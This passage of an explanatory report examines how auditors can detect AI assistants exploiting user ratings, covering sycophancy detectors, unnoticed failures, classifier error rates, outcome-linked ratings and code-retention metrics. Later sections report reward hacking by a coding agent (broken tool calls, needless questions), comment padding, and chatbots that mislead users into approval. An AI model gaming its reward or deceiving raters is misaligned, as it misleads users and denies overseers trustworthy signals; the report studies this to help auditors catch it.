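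Recognising sycophancy from the answer alone is much harder. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 290,460 answers from 17 models and marked those in which a model had reversed its usual opinion to match the user's stated preference. The best detector ranked a sycophantic answer above a non-sycophantic one about 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Two small language models with no special training did little better than guessing, and detectors did worse on models they had not been trained on. An auditor who compares rates before and after a model change should therefore recheck the classifier on the new model. But these detectors were not given the user's message, and the researchers had told the models not to mention the user's preference, so the task was harder than grading a full conversation.

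### Corrections that users make

An auditor can also look for signs that users noticed a problem. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sort negative reactions into four types: rephrasing the request, saying the answer is wrong, saying how to fix it, and asking for missing information. They labelled every user turn after the first in 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and found that more than half of those turns contained feedback, most of it negative.

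Feedback is hard to classify even for people. If a user asks for a label on a chart axis, the assistant may have left out something obvious, or the user may just have thought of an improvement. Two of the researchers agreed fairly well on whether a turn contained feedback, with a kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. For the exact type of feedback, kappa was 0.60.

GPT-4o-mini did much worse. Only 61% of the turns it marked as feedback were feedback, and it found only 36% of the actual feedback. A newer model would probably do better, but a count of complaints from a detector this inaccurate is a poor estimate of how many users complained.

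Praise is hard to interpret too. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Liu, Zhang and Choi found that many users praised a model to encourage it to go along with harmful requests. A complaint doesn't always mean that the assistant failed, either. Shao and colleagues found friction in 49.7% of Claude conversations, and users tried to recover from it in 78.7% of those. But users and Claude often both contributed to the friction, and it often helped users work out what they wanted.

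The worst problem for an audit of exploitation is that users don't correct errors they haven't noticed. Suppose one model makes 100 errors, and users notice and correct 40. A second model makes 25 errors, and users catch the same proportion, so they correct 10. A third makes 100 errors but hides them so well that users notice and correct only 10. The second and third models get the same number of corrections, and by that count both look four times as good as the first.

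Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to count the errors that users let pass. They had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, and it found failures in 62,557. In 79% of these the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the failure was visible, and the other 9% were mixed. Visible failures were especially associated with software development, where users can often see that something doesn't work.

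The 79% of failures counted as invisible may include many that users noticed. In 63% of the conversations the user wrote only one message, and many of these users may have seen that the answer was bad and left. In longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%.

The labels are also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of cases when both worked from the same summary of warning signs but on only 86% when they worked from the conversations themselves, and they could both be wrong even where they agreed.

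To see whether newer models have the same problem, Potts and Sudhof had four of them answer 2,000 of the single-message prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were again invisible. The lower failure rate is informative, but the invisibility is much less so because the users never saw the new answers and could not object to them.

### When most of the flags are wrong

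Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare enough. Suppose a model seriously misleads the user in 0.1% of a million conversations, and a classifier catches 90% of these cases (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of the other conversations (its specificity).

- Of the 1,000 misleading conversations, it flags 900 and misses 100.
- Of the other 999,000, it wrongly flags 1% of them, or 9,990.

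It flags 10,890 conversations, about 1.09% of the total, but only 900 of those flags, or about 8%, are correct. An auditor who reported the share of flagged conversations as the rate of the behaviour would overstate it almost elevenfold. This problem can arise in practice because some behaviours are that rare. In the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, severe distortion of beliefs occurred in fewer than one in a thousand.

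Grader errors distort the measured rates of common behaviours less than those of rare ones, but they still matter. If Anthropic's grader had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, a measured sycophancy rate of 9% would imply a true rate of about 4.7%, and more than half the flags would be wrong.

False flags also distort comparisons of ratings. Suppose that users give a thumbs-up to 90% of the misleading conversations they rate and 70% of the others, and that they are equally likely to rate both kinds. If the classifier's errors are unrelated to the ratings, then

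observed gap = true gap × (misleading share of flagged chats − misleading share of unflagged chats)

About 8.3% of flagged conversations are misleading, compared with 0.01% of the rest, so a true gap of 20 points shrinks to about 1.7 points. An auditor might conclude that users hardly reward misleading responses.

Classifier errors can also create a false gap in ratings. Suppose instead that users rate misleading conversations no differently from others, but the classifier tends to flag warm, friendly conversations by mistake, and 80% of the ratings on those are positive. The flagged group then gets about 79% thumbs-up and the unflagged group 70%, a 9-point gap that comes entirely from friendliness.

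Auditors can account for false flags by having people read a random sample of the flagged conversations. If the readers confirm 41 out of 500, an estimated 8.2% of the flags are right, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points. Auditors can then compare ratings using only the confirmed cases. With 41 rated cases, though, a thumbs-up share of 90% would have a margin of about 9 points, so a precise comparison would require checking several thousand flags. A second classifier could reduce the number of conversations people need to read. If it were as accurate as the first and made independent errors, about 89% of the conversations flagged by both would be misleading. Two language models are likely to share some errors, so people would still have to check the result.

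Reviewers cannot learn what the classifier missed by reading only flagged conversations. In the example, about one unflagged conversation in 10,000 is misleading. If reviewers read 1,000 unflagged conversations and find nothing, the true share could still be as high as 0.3%, three times the behaviour's actual overall rate. They can estimate it more efficiently by reading extra conversations that scored just below the flagging threshold and weighting the results by how often each score occurs.

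It is tempting to skip the reading and correct the total with published error rates. The formula is

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a specificity of 99%, it correctly gives 0.1%. With 99.1% it gives about 0.2%, and with 98.9% it gives slightly less than zero. For this to work, an auditor would have to know the specificity on the same kind of conversations to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

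Moore and colleagues show that checking flagged messages by hand can be practical. Their model flagged 81 messages as expressing suicidal thoughts and 133 as expressing violent ones. Two researchers read them all and confirmed 69 of the first group and 82 of the second. So few false flags among so many messages imply a specificity far above 99%. The strict threshold for codes concerning harm helped to limit false flags, but it also misses more cases, so the confirmed counts are minimums.

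A company that promises not to read private conversations has fewer conversations on which to check a grader's accuracy by hand. In its study of personal advice, Anthropic checked a small number of grades by hand, using conversations that users had shared through the feedback button. Because users chose which conversations to rate, the grader may make different errors on the rest.

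## Comparing users' ratings with later outcomes in conversations

A transcript may show that an assistant praised an investment, but it rarely shows how the investment performed. To find out whether the answer deserved the user's thumbs-up, an auditor can match the rating to later information about the outcome and look for well-liked answers that turned out badly.

### Matching ratings to outcomes

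In an invented example, an assistant encourages 1,000 users' plans and advises against another 1,000, and every user rates the answer. Encouragement gets 800 thumbs-up and discouragement gets 600. A year later, 240 of the 800 no longer approve of the answer, and neither do 60 of the 600. That leaves 560 approvals for encouragement and 540 for discouragement, so encouragement's lead has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 2. If 100 of the users who disliked the discouragement have since become grateful for it, discouragement is ahead.

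A single outcome does not prove that an answer was good or bad. A user can follow good interview advice and not get the job, or follow a reckless stock tip and make money. The auditor therefore has to compare outcome rates across many answers, and the groups being compared still have to contain similar users.

The clearest outcome is a fact the auditor can check, such as whether a tax deadline fell on the date the assistant gave, but many questions have no checkable answer. An auditor can also see whether a user returns with the same problem. That is harder to interpret, because a user who has given up on the assistant won't return, and a user who does return may only want help with the next step.

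Expressed regret is closer to the definition of genuine preference, since it shows that the user no longer approves after seeing the consequences. But people can regret only the mistakes they notice, and they sometimes regret sensible decisions that turned out badly by chance. A follow-up survey can reach people who would never have mentioned the outcome, but it relies on their memory of the advice, which can change once they know how things turned out.

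Linking ratings to later outcomes is often the hardest part. Anthropic's feedback data no longer identify the user, and the outcome may appear in another conversation, in an email or nowhere. The delay also ranges from hours for a recipe to possibly years for advice about a career change, and by then the company will have replaced the model.

Attrition, the loss of people before the follow-up, can distort the result even when ratings are correctly linked to outcomes. Suppose 1,000 users liked an answer that harmed 100 of them. If half of the unharmed users reply to a survey but only a fifth of the harmed ones do, the company receives 450 good reports and 20 bad ones, and the rate of harm appears to be about 4% instead of 10%. If anger makes harmed users more likely to reply than unharmed ones, the survey overstates the rate of harm.

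### Approval and regret in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?*, the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, is the main large-scale attempt to compare approval with signs of harm. Sharma and colleagues measured what they call disempowerment potential, which covers the risk of distorting the user's beliefs, replacing the user's value judgments with the assistant's, and leading the user to act against their own values. Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the remaining 110,233 for this risk, from none to severe.

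Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of the full sample, or about 1,140 conversations. Severe forms of the other two kinds were rarer, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those on software. The grades are approximate. In a check of 50 conversations, Opus gave the same grade as a person 74% of the time and came within one step 96% of the time.

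The researchers also searched for signs that potential harm had become actual harm. In about 720 conversations (0.048%), the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Some believed that the police or intelligence agencies were watching them, and some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. Most of these users still held their false beliefs. In about 270 other conversations (0.018%), the user had acted on Claude's guidance and then disowned the action. Typically, they had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and later wrote things like "it wasn't me".

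The researchers regard these rates as lower bounds, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so. The classifiers were checked against only a handful of known cases, though, so false alarms could have inflated the rates. The researchers argue that error-prone classifiers would have flagged far more conversations, but so few were flagged that even a very low rate of false alarms could account for many of them.

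Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of them. The thumbs-up rate was higher than this baseline in conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and also in those where the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was well below the baseline in conversations where users had acted on Claude's guidance and regretted it.

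The study's most informative result is that approval stayed high where users had apparently not noticed a problem and fell sharply where they had. High approval for potential distortion has an innocent explanation, since people who ask for a firm answer may simply like getting one. But if being misled reliably put people off, they should have given low ratings to conversations that left them with false beliefs. An auditor would expect this difference in ratings if some of the approval depended on users not noticing the problem, as it does in rater exploitation.

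Part of the contrast, however, comes from the labels, which tend to pick out unhappy users for regretted actions and happy users for false beliefs. To label a regretted action, the instructions required the transcript to contain both the action and some regret, resentment or recognition that it did not reflect the user's own judgment. People who have just told Claude that they regret taking its advice tend to click thumbs-down, which is how the researchers explain the low ratings. For false beliefs, statements of new conviction counted as evidence, including thanks to Claude for opening the user's eyes. People who write such things are probably pleased with the conversation.

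The outcome and the rating also come from the same conversation, so the comparison is not a true longitudinal join. The classifiers read only the turns before the message that the user rated. A user who regretted sending a message had already sent it, seen the reaction and complained to Claude before giving the rating. To show that approval was premature, an auditor would need the user's rating from when Claude first drafted the message and evidence of the regret a week later. Nobody knows whether the people who clicked thumbs-down would have clicked thumbs-up earlier.

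The researchers also caution that they treated each rating as applying to the whole conversation, though the user may have liked something other than the distorting part. They never observed how the same user would have rated a less distorting response, and the raters were self-selected.

Timing also complicates the above-baseline results, because the published comparison combines all the months. Overall approval rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. Flagged conversations also became more common over that period, so a larger share of them came from months when users gave higher ratings anyway. If flagged conversations were twice as common from May 2025 onwards as before, this alone would put their approval at 80.7%, about a point above the baseline. Comparing conversations within each month would remove this timing effect, which cannot explain the low ratings for regretted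 actions.

### The rise during 2025

Moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common in the rated conversations over the year, increasing sharply around June 2025 but staying below 10%. Signs that users had adopted false beliefs reached about 1% of rated conversations by August and then partly declined.

The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which may have behaved differently from earlier models. But it continued gradually for several months, and a change of model alone would more likely have caused a sudden jump. Conversations about high-risk subjects such as mental health and relationships also made up a growing share of the ratings, but this can't fully explain the increase, because the rate rose within those subjects too.

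The users may have changed instead. Signs of vulnerability increased markedly, perhaps because people became more willing to confide in Claude, or because more vulnerable people began to leave ratings. Better models could even raise the rate of potential distortion by reducing other complaints. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations have potential for distortion and 300 are complaints about broken code. If better code eliminates those complaints, the same 50 conversations rise from 5% of the total to about 7%.

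Sharma and colleagues also checked whether a subject made up a larger share of the ratings in months when distortion was more common in that subject. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and psychology and −0.92 for software development. These correlations are weak evidence about what users want, since any two quantities that rise steadily over 14 months will be strongly correlated. The researchers note that the same pattern could appear even if users disliked distortion in every subject, as long as they disliked it less in some than in others.

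### Whether the reward model shared the users' taste

To see whether training would reward the responses that users rated highly, the researchers tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. The model was about the same size as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that ended with a message inviting a disempowering reply, such as a plea to be told what to do, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to draw one. Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 responses to each.

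As the researchers used the preference model to select the highest-scoring response from more and more candidates, the share of disempowering responses barely changed. Unlike the raw thumbs data, the preference model thus did not strongly favour such responses, but it did not robustly discourage them either.

Individual cases show why this result is hard to interpret. In one, an overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten by 1 p.m. asks the assistant to "just decide for me". A response that orders the user to eat and then work for 45 minutes scored 0.84, while one that gives much the same advice but leaves the decision to the user scored −0.14. The study counts the first response as disempowering, but the stakes were low, the user had asked for a decision, and many people would still prefer that response afterwards. The automated grader was also inconsistent, and sometimes classified responses with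 identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "you know best". A better test of exploitation would use prompts where following the assistant's advice leads to a result the user would clearly reject.

### Following users after the conversation

Few published studies link a person's rating of an AI conversation to what later happened to that person. More often, researchers find that people like an assistant and then measure whether its users, on average, do better or worse than other people. These group comparisons can show that people like an assistant that doesn't benefit them, but not that the most satisfied users fared worst.

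*Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports an experiment in which some patients had access to a medical chatbot. Of the users who answered a survey, 84% called it very helpful. However, patients with access reported less smooth communication with their doctors and less intention to follow the doctors' recommendations. Medical records showed no material change in whether patients followed through. It is unclear whether the chatbot did harm, since some friction may have been worthwhile if it prompted reasonable questions that a doctor did not welcome.

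*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compares patients' and clinicians' ratings of the same conversations. After correction for the number of tests, patients' satisfaction and sense of readiness were not significantly associated with the clinicians' grades. The researchers conclude that satisfaction is not a proxy for clinical quality. Their warning is fair, but the lack of a significant association does not show that the two are unrelated, and a clinician's grade is an expert opinion rather than a later outcome.

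Customer support seems well suited to comparing ratings with outcomes, because a company can often see whether it solved the problem. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) describes a model that predicted customers' ratings from their conversations, and examines 44 conversations selected because the ratings were surprisingly high compared with the predictions. In 29 of them, the assistant had not resolved the issue by the end. One customer had received only part of an order. The assistant could not fix this but recorded the details, and the customer gave a rating of five when the model had predicted two. That rating may be a fair reward for a competent handover. But the paper also describes assistants that sign off courteously with the task only partly done, and the rating alone does not distinguish the two cases. Because of how the 44 conversations were selected, they don't show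 how often customers give high ratings when their issue is unresolved.

The best evidence that users' ratings can differ from later outcomes comes from a randomised trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or used no assistant. Those with the sycophantic assistant consistently rated their conversations as more helpful, but they ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory. But they assigned the assistants at random, so it is hard to attribute both results to sycophantic assistants attracting people who seek flattery.

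Later ratings can also be misleading. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a personal problem or, in a control group, about hobbies. About 95% returned two to three weeks later, an unusually high share. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. On a five-point scale, they rated its effect on how they felt roughly one point higher than people who had not followed it.

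The gap was just as large in the control group, whose members had received suggestions about their hobbies, and the personal advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over the hobby chats. Perhaps people who are ready to make changes both follow suggestions and feel better afterwards. Without the control group, an auditor might have concluded that the advice had worked. Auditors therefore need a comparison group for delayed outcomes as much as for immediate ratings.

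Users sometimes give high ratings to chatbots that also benefit them. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports that people who had one session with a chatbot gave it 7.9 out of 10 when asked if they would recommend it, compared with 5.8 for a survey-only version, and that the chatbot produced a sustained reduction in distress. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), people likewise preferred a goal-setting chatbot to a questionnaire and made better progress on their goals. Researchers designed each chatbot to help with one problem, which may be why users liked what was good for them. An auditor who treated every popular answer as suspect would misjudge products like these.

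### Asking for a second rating

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, a small study by Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), comes closest to linking users' ratings with later outcomes in everyday chatbot use. The researchers built a browser extension called BITE that prompts people to rate the same conversation twice. The first prompt appears when someone talks to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about one of nine subjects, such as travel, shopping or homework. BITE then monitors the person's Gmail for a related message, such as a hotel confirmation, and prompts them to say whether they would now rate the conversation differently.

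Eight people used BITE for two weeks, and it recorded 182 conversations. They rated 71 of these twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed 40 times, 32 of them downward. Accuracy ratings fell 20 times and rose 3 times. One participant, relying on ChatGPT, had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that the policy was no longer in force. Others became more positive, including a participant who raised a rating after reading several research papers.

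This shows the method can work, but it is weak evidence that first ratings are generally too high. The fall in trust was the only statistically significant change among five measures (p = 0.045). If the five tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about a fifth of the time. The 71 pairs also came from only eight people. Repeated questions may have made them more critical, as one participant suggested, and ratings that start high have more room to fall.

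BITE's method of linking emails to conversations is also crude. It divides the number of distinct words that an email and a conversation share by the number of distinct words in the two together, and asks for a second rating only if the result is above 0.5. Suppose a conversation about a trip contains 400 different words and the hotel's confirmation email contains 100. Even if every word of the email also appears in the conversation, the score is only 0.25, so BITE would miss the booking. It also cannot detect more distant outcomes or those that never produce an email.

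Homework accounted for 69% of the recorded conversations, but Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not collect marks or any other objective result. They therefore can't tell whether a lower second rating reflects better judgment or only hindsight. For example, a student might give a sound explanation a lower rating after a bad exam.

Users' answers may also depend on when an auditor asks. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses the term "reflective endorsement" for how far people support what happened, judging by the preferences they hold at a chosen later date. Someone who quits a job on an assistant's advice might be relieved after two days, frightened after two months and grateful after two years. An auditor has to choose the date before seeing the results. Otherwise, the auditor could pick whichever date supports the conclusion they prefer.

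### Showing people the outcome before they rate

Researchers can avoid the wait by simulating what happens next. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues start from the idea that a person who rates advice on the spot has to predict its consequences, and that the advice itself can distort the prediction. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and a suitable purchase is worth 1 to them and an unsuitable one −1. If p is the probability that the television has 8K, then

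expected value = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

If a chatbot persuades the shopper that p is 0.9, the purchase seems worth 0.8. If p is actually 0.2, the purchase is worth −0.6. Training on immediate ratings rewards the chatbot for raising the shopper's estimate of p, while training on ratings given after the outcome rewards it for helping the shopper buy the right television.

Liang and colleagues trained two versions of a small Llama model as shopping assistants, using another language model to play the customers and judge the service. That model judged one version's service immediately and the other's after receiving a simulated outcome. The researchers then randomly assigned 200 people to the two versions. Participants, each with a requirement to meet, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, rated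 the service again and could return the purchase.

| Chatbot trained on | First rating (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | Actual benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback in hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The measure of benefit is −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on how its price compares with that of the cheapest suitable one. An auditor who had only the first ratings would have judged the chatbots equally good. Among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the first rating did not correlate significantly with the actual benefit, so even a careful analysis of those ratings would not have identified the customers the chatbot had misled.

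These participants were shopping for products they would never own, to meet requirements set by the researchers, and one revealed fact determined whether the purchase was good. Few real decisions are so simple. Simulated outcomes are also only as accurate as the model that produces them. If the model wrongly predicts that a supplement cures arthritis, its simulated patients will recover, and the judge will favor a chatbot that recommends it. Liang and colleagues point out that misleading the user does not increase the chatbot's reward, because the simulation does not depend on what the chatbot said. Their method can therefore remove a reward for deception without correcting honest mistakes.

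## Accepted code suggestions and what developers do with them next

Programming tools link approval to outcome most closely, because both happen in the same file. When a developer accepts a suggestion, the editor records the acceptance and can keep recording what the developer does to those lines, so the company does not have to match a rating to an email or send out a survey weeks later. Many outcomes also appear quickly, since a developer who runs the code may learn within minutes that it doesn't work.

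### From a suggestion to code that stays

Autocomplete tools such as GitHub Copilot show a suggestion in grey text at the cursor. The developer can press Tab to accept it or keep typing to ignore it. The acceptance rate is the share of shown suggestions that developers accept, and early evaluations usually measured only this rate. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) also checked whether each accepted suggestion was still in the file after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds. They called this a funnel because fewer suggestions reach each successive stage.

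One study covered 2,047 people who used a preview version of Copilot in early 2022. Over four weeks, the average user saw 1,872 suggestions and accepted 504, or 27%. A suggestion counted as mostly unchanged if the user's edits amounted to less than a third of its characters.

| Time after acceptance | Accepted suggestions still unchanged | Unchanged or mostly unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 65% | 86% |
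| 2 minutes | 57% | 81% |
| 5 minutes | 52% | 78% |
| 10 minutes | 48% | 76% |

Out of every 100 suggestions shown, users accepted 27. Ten minutes later, 13 of those were still intact, or 20 if small edits are allowed, so auditors who report a retention rate have to say how much editing they allowed.

The same people answered a survey about how productive Copilot made them feel. Ziegler and colleagues were surprised to find that the acceptance rate predicted the answers better than any measure of persistence. Its correlation with the average survey score was 0.24, while the share of accepted suggestions that stayed unchanged for ten minutes had no correlation with the score. The researchers suggest that a rough draft to tinker with may help a developer more than a correct but obvious line.

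That may be true, but acceptance and the survey both record the developer's opinion. A tool that persuaded people to accept bad code would probably also make them feel productive, so the correlation can't show that acceptance is the better measure of how much the tool helps. At 0.24, it also explains only about 6% of the variation in the survey scores. The researchers themselves mention a small study in which people liked Copilot but finished their tasks no faster.

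### A stricter definition of acceptance

Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service*, consider the ordinary acceptance rate misleading. Lightspeed is a Red Hat service that turns a plain description of a step into code in Ansible, a language for automating the setup of computer systems. The researchers count a suggestion as a "strong acceptance" only if the developer accepts it, does not delete it, edits less than half of it, and leaves its critical part, the module name, unchanged. The module name determines what kind of action the step performs.

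Among 3,910 people who used Lightspeed on more than one day, the ordinary acceptance rate was 65.9% (40,938 of 62,099 suggestions). These users later deleted 7,436 of the accepted suggestions, rewrote at least half of the text in another 2,713, and changed the module name in 306 more. Excluding these, which make up about a quarter of the acceptances, leaves 30,483 strong acceptances, or 49.1% of all suggestions.

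The stricter test also makes mistakes. In 346 cases, it counted a correct suggestion as a rejection because the user replaced a module's full name with its shorter form, often leaving the rest of the code almost untouched.

Lightspeed also collected star ratings with comments from 605 users, which show that an explicit rating may have little to do with the code. Two thirds of the negative comments came from people who could not get the service to work because of problems such as installation or login. Only 16% complained about poor suggestions.

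### What developers do in the first hour

The DECODE dataset records in more detail what happens to accepted code. In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) built it with data from a VS Code extension that saves the file whenever the developer pauses for a second. The dataset contains about 53,600 edits by 1,141 developers to 5,831 accepted completions. The researchers could follow half of the completions for 50 minutes or longer.

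Developers abandoned 31% of the completions within 15 minutes, and 21% of first edits removed the completion. When the first edit changed only details such as names or values, the next edit removed the completion 23% of the time. Developers who kept a completion tended to leave it nearly intact.

A language model sorted the edits by type and agreed with human raters 94% of the time on a sample. It classified 56% of edits as changing what the code did, 14% as improving its quality, 10% as adapting it to the developer's needs, and 9% as removing it.

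These rates may not apply to accepted suggestions in general. The researchers excluded almost three quarters of the original 4,110 developers while cleaning the data. They also discarded versions of the code that no longer resembled the original completion but kept complete removals. This could make removal look more common than it was, because completions that developers gradually rewrote beyond recognition could drop out of the data. The completions also come from 20 models from mid-2024 to early 2025, and current models are much better.

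Differences between the 20 models explained only about 0.2% of the variation in how much of a completion remained, even though the models ranged from GPT-4o mini to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Retention is evidently a noisy measure of quality, and an auditor would need a great many suggestions to detect a modest difference between two models.

### What a deletion can mean

Developers often delete an accepted suggestion because they no longer approve of it, as when they run the code and get an error. But they may also have changed plans, perhaps by deciding to use an existing library, in which case the deletion is not evidence of the code's quality. Or the suggestion may have served as a draft that showed them how to call an unfamiliar function before they wrote a version that suited the project.

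Sahoo and colleagues add that some Lightspeed users may have accepted a suggestion only because grey text is hard to read, and that others may have been trying one prompt after another to see what came out. If so, those acceptances were not signs of approval.

The ambiguity is greater with coding agents, which edit files and run commands by themselves. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 agent sessions from developers who had agreed to log their work on public projects. Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote was committed, meaning saved to the project's history. Developers chose not to keep most of the rest. Yet an automated grader gave 87.5% of the sessions at least 50 points out of 100 for success, so an agent can apparently do what the user asked even when the developer discards much of its code.

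In a quarter of the sessions, the developer wrote all the committed code and used the agent for tasks such as explaining code or finding bugs. A retention metric doesn't measure that kind of help.

An auditor can narrow down the reasons for a deletion by looking at what the developer did before and after it. If the developer's replacement follows the structure of the deleted code, the suggestion probably helped. If the developer pasted an error message into the chat just before deleting, it probably failed. Language models could make these judgments at scale, but they are not especially good at inferring from an edit what a developer wants. Liang and colleagues wrote 15 small problems in which a model saw a completion and the developer's first change to it, and had to produce the finished code. The best model scored 0.71 out of 1. When the leading models made errors, they usually undid the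 developer's change.

### Better numbers without better code

Acceptance depends on the developer as well as on the content of the suggestion. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 developers at a large technology company. Developers were more likely to accept a suggestion if they had accepted many before and if acceptance was common in the project. The length of the suggestion and its similarity to the preceding code made no significant difference.

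The researchers then built a model to predict acceptance from the developer's history, the project's history and the editor version. It used no features of the suggestion itself, yet it was right 92% of the time on data with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections. The study included so few developers that this figure may not hold elsewhere. Still, an auditor who compares two assistants with different users could easily mistake a difference in the users' habits for a difference in the assistants' quality.

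A company can also raise the acceptance rate without improving the code. Ziegler and colleagues warned that cutting suggestions in half would probably do this. Suppose developers accept 30 of 100 suggestions. The tool now shows only the first half of each, and offers the second half to the 30 who accept the first. If they accept that too, the tool has shown 130 suggestions and developers have accepted 60, so the rate has risen from 30% to 46% even though the code in the file is the same.

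GitHub originally optimised Copilot for acceptance rate. It later began to count retained characters too, because of a similar worry about short, simple suggestions. In 2025 it reported that its latest completion model had raised retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

Counting retained characters creates the opposite incentive, to make suggestions longer. Suppose developers accept and keep a 40-character suggestion 30% of the time, for an average of 12 retained characters per suggestion shown. If the tool adds a 60-character comment and the rate falls to 25%, the average rises to 25 characters. The metric more than doubles even though developers like the suggestion less. Developers also have little reason to delete a harmless comment.

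An early version of a GitHub code-completion model, trained with reinforcement learning, wrote overly long completions with too many comments, and GitHub then penalised unnecessary comments. GitHub does not explain how its staff noticed the problem. It describes the reward in terms of quality, relevance and helpfulness, and does not mention developers' acceptance of suggestions. The padding shows that a code model will exploit a reward that favours length, but it is not evidence that the model learned to do this from users' approval.

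### Training on developers' live reactions

Cursor uses acceptances as a reward. Jackson and colleagues trained its autocomplete model, Tab, on accepted and rejected suggestions, and the new version made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, developers accepted about as many suggestions as before, assuming they used Tab equally often. Most of the improvement evidently came from holding back suggestions that developers would have rejected. Fewer interruptions are a benefit, but someone who saw only the acceptance rate might conclude that the code itself had improved by 28%.

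The training method estimates how to improve a model from that model's own recent behaviour, so reactions to last month's version are of limited use. Cursor therefore releases new versions often. For Composer, its coding agent, the company also runs automated tests on each new version to catch serious regressions before release.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues found that this training made the agent's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the codebase and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Both measures are better evidence than thumbs-up clicks because they depend on what developers did after seeing the work. But Cursor bases the reward on the same kinds of reaction, so the test misses the same problems the reward does, as OpenAI's test of GPT-4o did.

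Composer nevertheless learned to escape bad rewards, both by making invalid tool calls and by asking needless questions. The invalid calls worked because Cursor left them out of the training data. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a successful task earns 1 and a failed one −1. If Composer has a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt earns an average of

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

A broken call earned nothing, which is better than −0.6. Training made failed attempts less likely but did not discourage broken calls, so broken calls presumably replaced honest attempts on hard tasks. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples with broken calls and treating them as failures. If a broken call also earns −1, an honest attempt is better whenever it has any chance of success. Cursor does not say how it discovered the problem.

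The needless questions worked because part of the reward came from Composer's edits, and a question contains no edit. Tab's reward is similar in that showing nothing earns zero, but this is deliberate. Tab's suggestions are unsolicited, so it should show nothing when its confidence is low. A developer who gives Composer a task wants it done, and a needless question wastes time.

Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, so the company could not penalise every question. But the reward never shifted back to favouring editing, and without a correction the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor changed the reward to stabilise that share but has not published the new formula.

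### Gaming the data and deceiving the user

The developer can see that a broken tool call leaves the task unfinished, so Composer gained no approval from making one. The broken call only kept the failure out of the training data, which is reward hacking but not rater exploitation. Needless questions are harder to classify because the developer can see them but may mistake them for diligence.

Where an auditor should look depends on whether a model is gaming the data pipeline or deceiving users. When a model games the pipeline, its reward improves but developers' actual reactions do not. An auditor can detect this by comparing the reward with the unfiltered log and by checking whether any filter has begun to discard more examples. When a model deceives users, the unfiltered log looks good too, because a developer who believes a false report that all the tests passed will accept the work and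 move on.

Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe how Cursor interprets developers' reactions to its agent's code. The company tracks a "Keep Rate", the share of an agent's changes still in the codebase after fixed periods, and uses a language model to judge from each user's reply whether they were satisfied. Cursor treats a pasted error report as a reliable sign of failure and a move to the next feature as a strong sign of success. The first inference is sound, but the second depends on whether the developer checked the work, because someone who has missed a bug will also move on.

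### Whether real users catch the cheating

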